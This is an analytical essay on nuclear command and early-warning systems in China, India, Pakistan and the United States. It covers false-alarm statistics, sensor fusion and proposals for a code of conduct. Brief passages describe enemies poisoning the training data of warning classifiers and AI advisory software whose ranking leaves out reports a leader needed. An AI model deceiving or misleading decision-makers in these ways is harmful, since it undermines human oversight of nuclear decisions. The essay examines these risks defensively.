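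The report also contains small errors. Hayes introduces seven nuclear states, describes six and later refers to five. He writes that Pakistan, like India, has deployed a missile-firing submarine, but Pakistan had only tested a cruise missile from an underwater platform. The argument does not depend on these details, but they are a reason to check the report's individual facts before relying on them.

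### Why better NC3 could be dangerous

Hayes argues that more NC3 can be dangerous. A network that can find new targets and redirect missiles during a war makes a limited nuclear war easier to fight, which alarms the other side. The other side may then prepare to attack the network. If both sides do this, each has a reason to strike first, before it loses the ability to give orders. Hayes says most analysts overlook this because they consider one country at a time. They assume more NC3 is always better because locks prevent accidents and sturdy radios make retaliation certain.

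Hayes adds that a third party might fake or stage an attack to set two nuclear states against each other, and that new technology could either reduce or increase the danger. Better data processing, for example, might reduce false alarms or convince a government that its own command system is about to become vulnerable.

The argument is persuasive for improvements such as electronic locks, which threaten nobody. It is weak for improvements like a system that tracks mobile launchers and sends their positions to missile crews, because that threatens any state that depends on hiding its launchers. Hayes also thinks that good NC3 can replace extra warheads, so the same investment might ease one rivalry and worsen another. He offers no way to measure which effect would be larger.

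### How an alert could spread

Hayes counts six pairs of states in the region that threaten each other with nuclear weapons:

- the United States and Russia;
- the United States and China;
- the United States and North Korea;
- China and Russia;
- China and India;
- India and Pakistan.

On this map, only the China–India pair connects Northeast Asia and South Asia. China could face a crisis in both regions at once while still monitoring Russia.

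The idea that such pairs form a single system comes from the Cold War. In a 1982 dissertation, Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, argued that American and Soviet command systems had become tightly coupled. Each side used sensors to watch the other's forces and adjusted its own in response, so a precaution by one could set off a series of reactions in both. *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2020) extends this argument to many states, treating their national command systems and the interactions between them as one global system.

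Hayes combines Bracken's idea with the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, so staff need to follow central instructions without delay. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, so the staff on the spot need freedom to work out what is going wrong. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to provide both central control and this freedom.

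Pakistan, for example, has to choose between keeping central control of its Nasr batteries and delegating the authority to launch. Under central control, it could lose a battery that is out of contact. If it delegates, a battery could start a nuclear war just as India and Pakistan were agreeing a ceasefire.

A partial solution is to centralise the power to fire but let any crew member halt a launch that looks wrong. This would strengthen negative control and weaken positive control, so a government that fears losing its weapons early in a war may reject it.

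#### From Washington to Rawalpindi

If the United States sent extra missile submarines to sea and moved bombers to Guam during a crisis over Taiwan, the alert could reach Pakistan in three steps.

1. China's Central Military Commission fears for its nuclear force and raises its alert level. Warheads leave the central depot, and DF-26 units leave their garrisons. They are responding to the United States, but the missile's range is about 4,000 kilometres, so many of the same units could hit Delhi.
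2. India notices, perhaps with help from American satellite images, which a 2020 agreement allows the two countries to share. It disperses some Agni missiles and sends a missile submarine to sea.
3. Pakistan sees that Indian launchers have moved. Some could be aimed at either China or Pakistan, so it sends out its own launchers and begins fitting warheads.

India might then respond to Pakistan's preparations, and China to India's. Although nobody in this example wants a war, the alert spreads because the same weapons can be used against two rivals, and an observer cannot tell which one they are meant for.

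A chain of three reactions is much less likely than any one of them. If China, India and Pakistan each had a one-in-three chance of reacting once the previous country in the chain had gone on alert, only one American alert in 27 would lead Pakistan to react. These odds are invented, but real ones would multiply in the same way.

Hayes documents no case of such a chain. His only example of a spreading alert is a hypothetical one in which terrorists use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon in Northeast Asia, and four states respond by making their own weapons easier to fire. He acknowledges that real cases would need careful historical work. Two years earlier, he and his colleagues had called the interaction of several nuclear states in a conflict "poorly understood".

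Recent crises offer little support for the idea that nuclear alerts spread from one country to another. Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another in Ladakh in 2020, China fired missiles around Taiwan in 2022, and India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. There is no public evidence that a third nuclear state raised its alert in response to any of these crises. A state might have done so secretly, and none of the crises began with a known American nuclear alert, so they don't fully test the idea.

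The evidence is better for a single link. Bruce Riedel, a former White House adviser, wrote that American intelligence saw Pakistan preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment during the 1999 Kargil conflict. The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa reported that India had also readied nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials denied Riedel's account, and neither his claim nor Chengappa's shows which side began preparing first.

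Alerts in Asia are also less tightly coupled than they were between the Cold War superpowers. As long as China keeps most of its warheads in storage, it could take days to respond to an American alert, which leaves time for the two governments to talk. If China put its silo missiles on early warning counterstrike, that response time could shrink to minutes. India and Pakistan already have only minutes to respond to each other, but neither can launch on warning.

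### Counting near misses

Hayes supports his warning by counting the occasions on which states came close to using nuclear weapons. He takes nine from *Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House study by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), and adds three from Asia: the 1958 crisis over the islands of Quemoy and Matsu, a reported near-launch of American missiles on Okinawa in October 1962, and a 1976 confrontation in Korea's demilitarised zone. Hayes gives the rate for these twelve occasions in four decades as about one every four years, while the publisher's summary gives one every three. The summary is closer to the average of one every 3.3 years, but the choice of which events and years to count affects the rate far more than the rounding does.

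| Incidents | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes's twelve | Four decades | 3.3 years |
| Hayes's twelve | 1958 to 1987 | 2.4 years |
| The same, with the five from autumn 1962 counted as one | Four decades | 5 years |
| Hayes's twelve and four later ones from Lewis and colleagues | 1958 to 2002 | 2.8 years |
| The same sixteen | 1945 to 2014 | 4.3 years |

Even with an agreed list, twelve events are too few to estimate a precise rate. If incidents happened independently and at a steady rate, twelve in forty years would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of one every 1.9 years to one every 6.5 years. Five of the twelve happened within about two months during and after the Cuban missile crisis, so they were clearly not independent, and the real uncertainty is larger.

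One of the twelve, the Okinawa incident, may not have happened. Former missile crew members have denied it, and Hayes cites an article reporting their denial.

The count is a particularly poor guide to South Asia. It stops in 1987, before India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so it leaves out Kargil in 1999 and the Kashmir standoff of 2001 and 2002, the two India–Pakistan cases that Lewis and colleagues list. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds militarised crises in 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. Not all of these came close to nuclear use, and a list that included them would mix political crises with technical failures such as faulty computer chips.

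Secrecy also distorts the evidence on nuclear near misses. Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use, relying heavily on declassified documents and testimony. They warn that the lack of known Chinese incidents does not mean there were none. US incidents dominate such lists partly because the United States has released more of its records.

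The publisher's summary also overstates the role of NC3 by describing it as integral to every incident. Lewis and colleagues attribute the 1962 British alert and the 1973 Israeli case to escalating conflict. Three of the nine cases Hayes took from them began with a clear failure in a warning system: a training tape mistaken for an attack, a faulty chip and a Soviet technical error.

The count shows that warning systems and crisis judgement have failed repeatedly, even in the richest nuclear states, but it cannot give the probability of nuclear war. None of the twelve incidents ended in nuclear use, yet even if each had carried a 22 per cent risk, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of that outcome (0.78 to the power of 12). The record therefore makes very high risks per incident unlikely, but it is compatible with a risk of one in ten or one in a thousand.

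### What Hayes recommended

Hayes considered a binding treaty on NC3 inconceivable at the time, so he proposed a voluntary global code of conduct modelled on the 2002 Hague code. States that join the Hague code report on their ballistic missile programmes and give notice of launches. India joined in 2016, but China and Pakistan have stayed out, which is a discouraging sign for a code on NC3, a far more secret subject.

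His recommendations include:

- talks within and between nuclear states on legal standards for NC3 and on minimum transparency;
- modern hotlines between nuclear commanders;
- a promise not to attack a nuclear state's high command with conventional weapons;
- tribunals, set up before any war, to try commanders who use or threaten to use nuclear weapons unlawfully;
- support, and sanctuary if necessary, for personnel who refuse illegal nuclear orders.

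Hotlines are the most practical item, but they work only if governments use them, and India did not use its military hotline to tell Pakistan about the BrahMos accident in 2022. The promise about high commands would fill a gap in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. That agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material, but not command posts. In May 2025 India struck an air base close to Pakistan's army headquarters.

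The last two proposals would face much stronger resistance. No nuclear state is likely to surrender its commanders to a tribunal set up by countries that reject nuclear weapons. Encouraging crews to refuse illegal orders could prevent a disaster, but it might also lead governments to put fewer people between the leader and the weapon.

Hayes also suggests testing command systems against the law. The US military already estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out in time. A legal test would have to check, among other things, whether crews would recognise an unlawful order and stop. Hayes suspects that no existing system could pass.

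*The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (Crawford, 2026) returns to the idea of a code and develops it from the perspective of international law. The Nautilus Institute funded the research, so the paper is evidence that the institute is still pursuing the proposal, but not that governments have taken it up.

### What has gone out of date

The most important claim to have become outdated is a forecast about China's warning satellites. Hayes quotes Cunningham's 2019 judgement that a satellite warning system was "unlikely to be operational for approximately another decade", or until about 2029. By December 2025 the Pentagon was publishing figures for how quickly the satellites detect a launch.

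The forecast was probably wrong when Hayes repeated it. By then China had launched TJS-2, TJS-5 and TJS-6, starting with TJS-2 in January 2017. China officially described them as communications tests, which makes the mistake understandable, but Putin had publicly announced Russian help nearly two years earlier. Cunningham's other point, that satellites would allow China to launch while under attack if it chose to, is still correct and has become more urgent.

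Hayes wrote his paper for a 2020 workshop, and parts of it are now out of date. He describes China as having a small land-based force and three large warning radars, but researchers revealed three new silo fields between June and August 2021, and analysts now list five radar sites. His account of Pakistan includes a joint headquarters whose chairmanship parliament has since abolished. His long discussion of how COVID-19 might incapacitate leaders and missile crews is also dated, though the question of who takes over from a sick leader is still relevant.

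### SIPRI's inventory of AI

Hayes devotes only a few sentences to AI. A 2020 SIPRI volume of essays on South Asia, edited by Petr Topychkanov, covers the subject in more depth. Its contributors, who included Indian and Pakistani specialists, wrote before language models became widely used. The volume is now mainly useful as a record of what experts expected from drones, image recognition and machine learning when the region's armed forces had little of this technology in service.

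In SIPRI's February 2026 inventory, Lora Saalman sets out to list what now exists in China, India and the United States. She relies on official documents for policy, where she can find them, and on technical papers, press reports and company publicity for weapons. She picks out the weapon systems with the "strongest potential" for AI, so a system can appear on the list because AI would be useful in it, without evidence that anyone has installed any.

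The table gives examples from the inventory. The last column shows whether the software's output could help warn leaders, inform their decision or carry their order.

| Function | Example | Evidence | Possible part in NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | China's DF-26 and hypersonic gliders | AI would help them hit moving ships or evade defences | None, since it works after launch |
| Combining radar data | Work at a Chinese state missile company since 2015 | Research | Warning |
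| Analysing satellite images | China's Jilin-1, with 95 per cent precision on small objects | Press report from 2022 | Warning, by tracking ships or launchers |
| Processing foreign text | System for a Chinese Strategic Support Force unit | Purchase order | Intelligence for a decision |
| Wargaming | AlphaWar, from a Chinese military supplier | Company publicity | Training |
| Missile production | India's Agni and Prithvi | Statement by a laboratory director in 2025 | None |
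| Ship management | India's next warships, including nuclear vessels | Analysts' belief | None directly |
| Uncrewed vehicles | Chinese and Indian underwater drones | Products and prototypes | None directly, though they could hunt submarines |

The evidence for several entries is weaker than it looks. Saalman writes in the summary that China "has integrated" functions such as precision guidance into its missiles, but the main text mostly says that AI could or may improve them. Many of the Chinese contracts date from 2020 and are taken from a single American study of military purchasing. They show that units wanted the products six years ago, but not whether the products worked or are still in use.

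The Indian entries need similar care. The inventory lists India's Rafale fighters as having an image processor, but its sources include a November 2024 article about an upgrade. India had received the jets by 2022 and would have had to buy that upgrade separately. Saalman also infers from France's upgrades to its own Mirage jets that India's may contain AI. She includes Akash among missiles that carry nuclear warheads, though it is an air-defence missile that analysts do not normally count in India's nuclear force.

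#### A nuclear-capable aircraft is not a command system

Even a well-documented entry may have no bearing on NC3. If a Rafale's software identifies a bridge faster, the pilot can bomb it more accurately, but the prime minister learns nothing new about an incoming attack, and the pilot still needs the same order to use a nuclear weapon. Such software could still affect nuclear risk, for instance by making conventional attacks on missile launchers easier, but that danger is different from a machine misleading the person who gives the order.

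The Chinese work on radar data and satellite images comes closest to NC3, because warning officers could use the results. The inventory contains no direct evidence that they do, and no evidence that AI authenticates, transmits or issues nuclear orders in China or India. Hayes's statement that China "semi-automated" its nuclear orders in 1998 refers to the missile force's automated command system, which predates modern machine learning.

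The American entries are backed by better evidence. The US Air Force's nuclear weapons centre publishes a list of its work, which includes very-low-frequency receivers, terminals for aircrews and the president's conference lines, and Saalman sees potential for AI in all of them. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards using AI in nuclear systems. His wording suggests that adoption was incomplete even in the United States. Neither China nor India has published anything comparable. A 2022 Indian defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear".

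The inventory omits Pakistan, although the Pakistani air force opened an AI centre in 2020. The omission does not show that Pakistan lacks military AI, but it makes the survey much less useful for South Asia, where India's drones and image software matter largely because of how Pakistan might respond to them.

### How far the reviews confirm one another

Hayes and Saalman agree that India reveals very little about its NC3, but their findings are not fully independent, because Saalman cites Hayes on the subject and both use the same 2019 paper on India. Hayes takes most of his account of China from Cunningham, including the satellite forecast.

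Saalman draws on a 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, that partly disagrees with older accounts. In that study, as in Cunningham's account, nuclear orders can go straight from the Central Military Commission to launch units, but joint theatre command posts, which also run conventional campaigns, are expected to collect and analyse data from China's warning sensors. If so, an enemy that bombed a theatre headquarters to win a conventional battle could also damage China's nuclear warning. Other evidence suggests that the satellites and large radars report to the commission through the Aerospace Force. Both could be true if the theatre posts handle warnings of aircraft and cruise missiles while the commission receives warnings of ballistic missiles.

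## AI in early warning and the problem of false alarms

Some of the Chinese research that SIPRI lists could help warning officers decide whether a hot spot on a satellite image is a missile. Supporters of such work hope for fewer false alarms and more time to think. An academic at Dalian Maritime University, for example, argued in 2022 that AI would make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. It might, but attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. The usual remedy is to check the detection against a second kind of sensor, but this check loses much of its value if software combines the data from both sensors before anyone has compared them.

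The best public figures on how many possible missile launches early-warning operators must assess are American. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If both figures describe the same events, only about five a month are real, and those are tests or missiles fired in other countries' wars. Operators dismiss nearly all the false alarms long before a warning could reach the president.

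### How software could reach a verdict

A warning system that used machine learning throughout might work like this:

1. An infrared satellite photographs the same region every few seconds. Software removes the steady background of warm ground and sunlit cloud, marks any point brighter than its surroundings, and joins the points from successive images into a track.
2. A classifier, which is a program trained on past tracks that people have labelled, examines the track's speed, acceleration and changing brightness. It might compare this infrared signature with those of known missiles, a method that Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes. It then gives the track a score between 0 and 1.
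3. Once the object rises above a radar's horizon, the radar measures its distance, direction and speed. Another classifier uses these measurements, and the way the echo flickers as the object turns, to tell a warhead from a decoy, a satellite or debris.
4. Software projects the infrared track forward and checks whether the radar has found something where the missile ought to be.
5. A fusion program combines all the evidence into one score. If the score passes a threshold, officers receive an alert with a predicted place and time of impact.

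The American project that Sodders describes aims to sort real tracks from false ones. Anita McCorvey, an official at the Space Force's procurement command, and her team proposed a program that learns from operational logs and weighs dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, they found it could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. The command expected to accept it for operations by early 2025.

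Removing 80 per cent of 1,200 false alarms still leaves 240 for each real event. An operator who took every remaining track for a missile would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time, so the program would save a lot of labour, but the later checks would still be needed. The program missed no real events in the trial, but the trial may have included too few to show that it would seldom miss one. If the mix of tracks was the same as in daily operations, only about 83 of the 100,000 were real, and a program that missed 3 per cent of launches would have had about an 8 per cent chance of detecting all 83.

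### Where a classifier can fail

Nobody can test a classifier on real nuclear attacks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it detects at least 99 per cent of them, engineers would have to test it on 299 attacks without a miss. They have test launches instead, which usually involve one missile on a known range, often after public notice. A classifier trained on these learns to recognise a launch, but Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a threat also requires an understanding of the political and military situation, which the classifier may lack.

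Engineers can measure false alarms more easily because harmless events are plentiful, but very low rates take a long time to prove. To show that a program errs on fewer than one harmless event in a million, they would have to run it on about three million of them without a mistake. At the American rate of 6,500 events a month, collecting that many would take about 38 years.

Classifiers are also unreliable on data unlike anything in their training. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, which generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The radar's designers had not allowed for such echoes, and a machine learning program trained without them could make the same mistake. A new type of missile or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere might cause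 equally serious errors.

An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. It could disguise an attack as a satellite launch, or stage a false attack to provoke a reaction. Chinese writers discuss a subtler method, data poisoning, in which an enemy works out how a model weighs information and then exposes or hides things to make the model's output wrong. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports both this worry and the hope that AI will separate false warnings from real ones. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, add that officers may not notice corrupted training data because they cannot see how the model reached its output.

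A classifier's confidence score can also mislead. A score of 0.99 means a 99 per cent chance of a missile only if engineers have checked that about 99 of every 100 events with that score turned out to be missiles. They can check this for ordinary launches but not for a mass attack, and classifiers often give high scores to unfamiliar inputs because they have to choose among the categories they know. An officer who sees "0.99" with a few minutes left may not think to ask how engineers tested the score.

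### What an alarm is worth

People who forget how rare attacks are can misread alarms from even an accurate detector. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose for illustration that one in every 10,000 events a warning system examines is an attack, and that a sensor raises the alarm for 99 per cent of attacks and 0.1 per cent of harmless events.

With p as the share of events that are attacks, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm means an attack is

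p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

In a hypothetical set of 10 million events, 1,000 are attacks, and the sensor detects 990 of them. It also raises false alarms for 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless events. Only 990 of its 10,989 alarms, or 9 per cent, are therefore real, even though it classifies 99.9 per cent of all events correctly.

The mathematical case for dual phenomenology comes from adding a second sensor with the same error rates and counting only the events on which both raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, both detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks. They both raise a false alarm on only about 10 harmless events, because the second sensor responds to one in 1,000 of the 9,999 that set off the first. When both raise the alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore 99 per cent.

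The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two sensors' false alarms are independent. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, they will give false alarms together about 1,000 times, and a double alarm will be little more reliable than a coin toss.

| False alarms that both sensors share | Chance that a double alarm is a real attack |
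|---|---|
| None | 99 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 90 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 49 per cent |
| All | 9 per cent |

The assumed likelihood of an attack before the alarm matters just as much. If leaders in a severe crisis think that one event in 100 is an attack, a single sensor's alarm implies a 91 per cent chance of attack instead of 9 per cent. They would be right to take the alarm more seriously than in calmer times. But a crisis can also produce more false alarms, because armies hold exercises, jam each other's sensors and move missiles. In that case, 91 per cent would be too high.

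### What exposed the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 American warning computers showed a Soviet attack of 250 missiles, and then of 2,200. Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow got into the live display, though the press blamed a training tape. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, was about a minute from telephoning Carter when an aide told him that other warning systems had reported no launches. Those systems were radars and infrared satellites, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

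In June 1980 the same headquarters sent out messages in which 2s had replaced some of the zeros in the count of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off further action because the sensors again showed nothing unusual. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

In September 1983, Oko, a partly automated Soviet satellite system, gave a false warning of a handful of American missiles, probably because its sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as exhaust plumes. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. He reported a malfunction, and ground radar later detected no missiles.

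In the two American cases, the satellites and radars had worked properly. The fault was in the computers that combined and displayed their data, and officers found it because they could also check the data from each sensor. If they had seen only the combined display, nothing on it would have shown that it was wrong.

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, warned Carter to expect another false alert from an unrelated fault, and trusted "human safeguards" to catch it. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who was less confident. He argued that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if relations had been worse. The test launches would have looked like independent confirmation of an attack.

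### How fusion can weaken the second check

A fusion program usually has to assume something about how its sensors' errors are related. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies the strength of one sensor's evidence by the strength of the other's. In the illustrative case, it would report a 99 per cent chance of attack whenever both sensors responded, even if shared faults meant that the correct figure was 49 per cent.

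Fusion can also create shared faults. Both sensors may feed the same computer, as they did in 1979. Their classifiers may have been trained on the same simulated missiles and so make the same mistakes. A satellite alert may direct a radar to an area and cause its software to accept a fainter echo there than it normally would. The radar detection then depends partly on the satellite alert. If officers receive a single score, they may be unable to find out which sensors it depended on.

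This is especially important for China, because its radars might not detect an American warhead until a few minutes before impact. Until then, a leader who acted on the program's combined assessment would be relying on infrared data alone, however many sensors the program is connected to. Hays sees a similar danger in the American system, where automation built for speed might bypass the sensors that should confirm the first signs of an attack.

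#### The case for fusion

Richter and Tom worry about sensor fusion in China, but they acknowledge that combining data from several sensors reduces the effect of noise or error in any one of them, speeds up detection and keeps the system working if a sensor fails.

Combining data from two sensors can greatly reduce the share of missiles missed without raising the false-alarm rate. For example, a missile's signal might be four times as strong as the typical noise, with the noise random and following a bell curve. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a single sensor would miss about 18 per cent of such missiles. A system that needs separate alarms from two sensors would miss about 3 per cent, and a program that adds the two raw signals before deciding whether to raise an alarm would miss about 0.5 per cent.

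This advantage matters less for detecting a surprise attack on China's silos than for detecting a single missile or faint targets such as stealthy cruise missiles. An attempt to destroy the silos would involve a great many missiles, and a system that missed 3 per cent of them would still detect the attack. The calculation also covers only random noise. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 came from a test program, a faulty chip and sunlight, and adding more signals together would not have prevented any of them.

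The possible loss of a sensor is a better argument for fusion software. An enemy planning a first strike would want to blind China's radars beforehand, and a strict rule requiring two sensors to confirm an attack would then leave it unconfirmed. Fusion software could keep working with the remaining data. It would also do so if a radar had merely broken down, so officers need to know that a source has stopped sending data and why.

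#### Designs that keep separate verdicts

A state can merge data from different kinds of sensors and still use each kind to check the other. The most direct way is to give each kind its own classifier, trained on different data and running on a separate computer, and to show officers both results next to the fused score. The fusion program can then handle the tasks it does best, such as predicting where a missile will land, while officers use the separate results to decide whether there is a missile at all. A network that merges raw measurements from the start does not produce separate results, so engineers would have to build the separate classifiers alongside it.

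The number of sensors required can also depend on the action. An alarm from one sensor could be enough to wake the leader and send crews to shelters, while a launch order would require alarms from two. Hays suggests that data from American infrared satellites alone might justify waking the president, but asks how much weight to give lower-quality data from newer networks of small satellites. Agahi describes software that looks for odd patterns in the readings and warns that a sensor may be faulty.

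War on the Rocks' *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019) proposes an algorithm that would generate the case that an alert is false, using more than technical sensor data. The article quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the existing system leaves a decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". A counter-argument would be valuable when everyone assessing the alert is frightened. But a program built to produce one would also do so during a real attack, and it would be hard to establish how often it was right. It would help most if it used evidence that the warning system had not, such as whether the supposed attacker's forces and leaders were behaving normally.

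### What Chinese researchers have published

In April 2026 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published a study by Richter and Tom that is the fullest attempt to find out whether China keeps assessments from different kinds of sensor separate. Richter and Tom doubt that China requires two kinds of sensor to agree, and conclude that it hopes to control false alarms with better technology.

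Their evidence includes several technical papers. Xue Guibin and colleagues, who belong to army units linked to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang, designed a system that would merge data from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Li Changxi and colleagues in 2017, and Lin Han and colleagues in 2018, used a neural network to combine different sensors' measurements of a missile's features into a single output.

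Other Chinese engineers work directly on false alarms. Li Wenjie and colleagues, some of them at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, published studies in 2019 and 2020 on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. In 2021 Liu Hongliang and two co-authors proposed combining several scans before a system accepts a detection. Richter and Tom observe that the proposed remedies are nearly all technical, and that the researchers say little about rules that would make commanders wait.

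These papers are good evidence of what Chinese engineers would like to build, but weaker evidence of how China would decide to launch, because they cover engineering and any rule on confirming an attack would be secret. Xue's paper is also only three pages long. The United States funds data-fusion research too, and has not given up dual phenomenology as a result. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data.

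China also needs to recognise ballistic missiles to shoot them down, so some of this research may have nothing to do with retaliation. However, Kania (2019) reports in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* that the state-owned China Electronics Technology Corporation displayed warning systems offering "multi-source fusion" at the 2018 Zhuhai air show. The company said its anti-missile warning system would support "strategic counterattacks" as well as missile defence, which is some evidence of a link to retaliation. The statement was part of a sales pitch with few technical details, and Kania found no unambiguous evidence at the time that China had put AI into its NC3.

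#### The count of 904 writings

Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, which found more concern about missed attacks than about false alarms. American military analysts tended to worry more about false alarms. The finding is plausible, since China has long feared losing a small arsenal in a first strike and has had no publicly known false alarm comparable to those of the Cold War.

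In *Fear of False Negatives*, Saalman called the review of 904 writings preliminary and found mostly cautious work on improving existing equipment. The writings came from a wide range of institutions, including ones for armoured forces and fibre optics, so not all of them are about nuclear warning. Gady (2018), in *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, asked whether missing an American first strike was the Chinese leadership's biggest nuclear fear. Saalman replied by defining a "false negative" broadly, as a failure to anticipate an attack and respond quickly enough, which could include surprise by a new kind of weapon. Saalman added that Chinese planners also recognised the danger of a false positive if someone fed false information into their systems. Kania describes the same fear of missed attacks, but draws on Saalman's research and so does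 not independently confirm it.

The count is also eight years old, and some later writers are more worried about false alarms. Richter and Tom mention a 2021 article in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, that used the incidents of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 2026 a study from two Chinese military institutes warned that algorithms could amplify wrong or misleading data during a crisis, according to Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Arabic-language account of a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The review also found that researchers feared American AI would cut the time for a nuclear decision to 90 seconds or less, which is a reason to automate more of the warning process despite the risk of error.

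#### What would change the assessment

Because outsiders cannot be sure, Richter and Tom list signs that would suggest China does require two sensors to agree:

- fused data play only an advisory part, which would probably mean that officers check other sensors before they report to leaders;
- China uses "dual algorithms", or a separate assessment for each type of sensor;
- leaders or political writers discuss the risk of false alarms more often.

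They find few of these signs in Chinese journals. This is unsurprising for the first two, because the arrangements would exist inside command centres and the army has no reason to publish them. Public discussion by leaders would be easier to detect, but it could be mere diplomacy. China could remove much of the doubt by stating that it will not launch on evidence from only one kind of sensor, without revealing anything about how well its radars work.

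### India and Pakistan

Neither India nor Pakistan has announced that it uses machine learning to warn of ballistic missiles. SIPRI found Indian officials reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI at all, and Pakistan has published even less than India. India's air-defence network combines tracks from many radars, and the air force could add a machine-learning classifier to it without outsiders noticing.

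The most concrete Indian project in public view is a commercial one by Digantara, a space company developing infrared satellites that would detect a missile while its engine is still burning. Its chief executive, Anirudh Sharma, told The Week (*Seconds matter*, 2026) that the interceptions during the May 2025 fighting with Pakistan all relied on radar and took place as the missiles came back down. He also argued that both sides would be less tempted to strike first if each knew that the other could detect and verify a launch. Sharma has a commercial interest in such satellites, and his argument depends on leaders having time to use the warning.

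Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated that missile flight times between India and Pakistan could be as short as 300 seconds. They also found that radar and infrared satellites would give roughly the same warning time, at best enough to confirm that the signals were genuine. An Indian infrared satellite would therefore add little warning time against Pakistan, but it would give India a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. In the illustrative calculation, adding such a sensor raises the share of alarms that are correct from 9 per cent to 99 per cent.

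Better classification of radar data would not have the same effect as adding a second kind of sensor. A flock of geese or turbulent air can fool a radar, according to Scientific American. The same conditions might fool several radars at once. Software that merged data from ten radars would reduce random noise, but it would still depend on one kind of evidence. Pakistan would face this limitation because it has no known warning satellites.

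*Scientific American* also reports that the radar India bought from Israel could determine a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, which would leave 190 seconds of a five-minute flight. American specialists once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false. Machine learning might shorten the assessment considerably, but the radar still could not detect a missile until it rose above the radar's horizon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger, considers it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile struck.

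Even if software could cut the time for detection and assessment to zero, which is impossible, sending an order and launching might still take five minutes, as it might with American missiles. A leader in Delhi would then have about one minute to decide during a 6.2-minute missile flight from Islamabad, and none during a five-minute flight. AI could make launch on warning possible in South Asia only by taking over the decision as well. Mian and colleagues wrote that any response to such a warning would have to be "predetermined and automatic", and that if the response was a nuclear launch, false alarms would create a significant likelihood of accidental war. Neither India nor Pakistan has said it wants such a system.

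AI could still help with decisions in which a mistake would do less harm, such as firing an interceptor, sounding a siren or moving the prime minister to a shelter. It could also identify a missile faster. When India accidentally fired a BrahMos into Pakistan in March 2022, a good classifier might have recognised the missile's type in flight from its speed and path, but it could not have determined whether the launch was deliberate.

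## AI advice to those who decide

After a warning reaches a leader, someone has to explain what it probably means and how the leader could respond. As far as outsiders know, officers and officials do this in China, India and Pakistan. A decision-support system could take over much of this work without having any role in giving the launch order. The government could then truthfully say that a human decides, even if software had selected most of what that person knew about the situation.

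### How software could shape a decision

Suppose India and Pakistan are on the third day of a crisis. Overnight, Indian satellites, drones and listening posts have produced 400 reports, and the national security adviser has 20 minutes before briefing the prime minister. Software sorts the reports, explains them and proposes what to do.

An AI system advising India's prime minister would first select which reports to present. If it ranks reports by how closely they match the expected signs of an attack, a report that some Pakistani launchers have returned to their garrison may be ranked fortieth, and the prime minister may never hear of it. Such an omission is harder to catch than a false statement, because nobody in the room knows that anything is missing.

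AI software may state what Pakistan intends, even though reports can show that launchers have left their bases but not why. A language model could still write that an attack is 70 per cent likely. The figure would look like a measurement, but there have been far too few nuclear crises to test such estimates.

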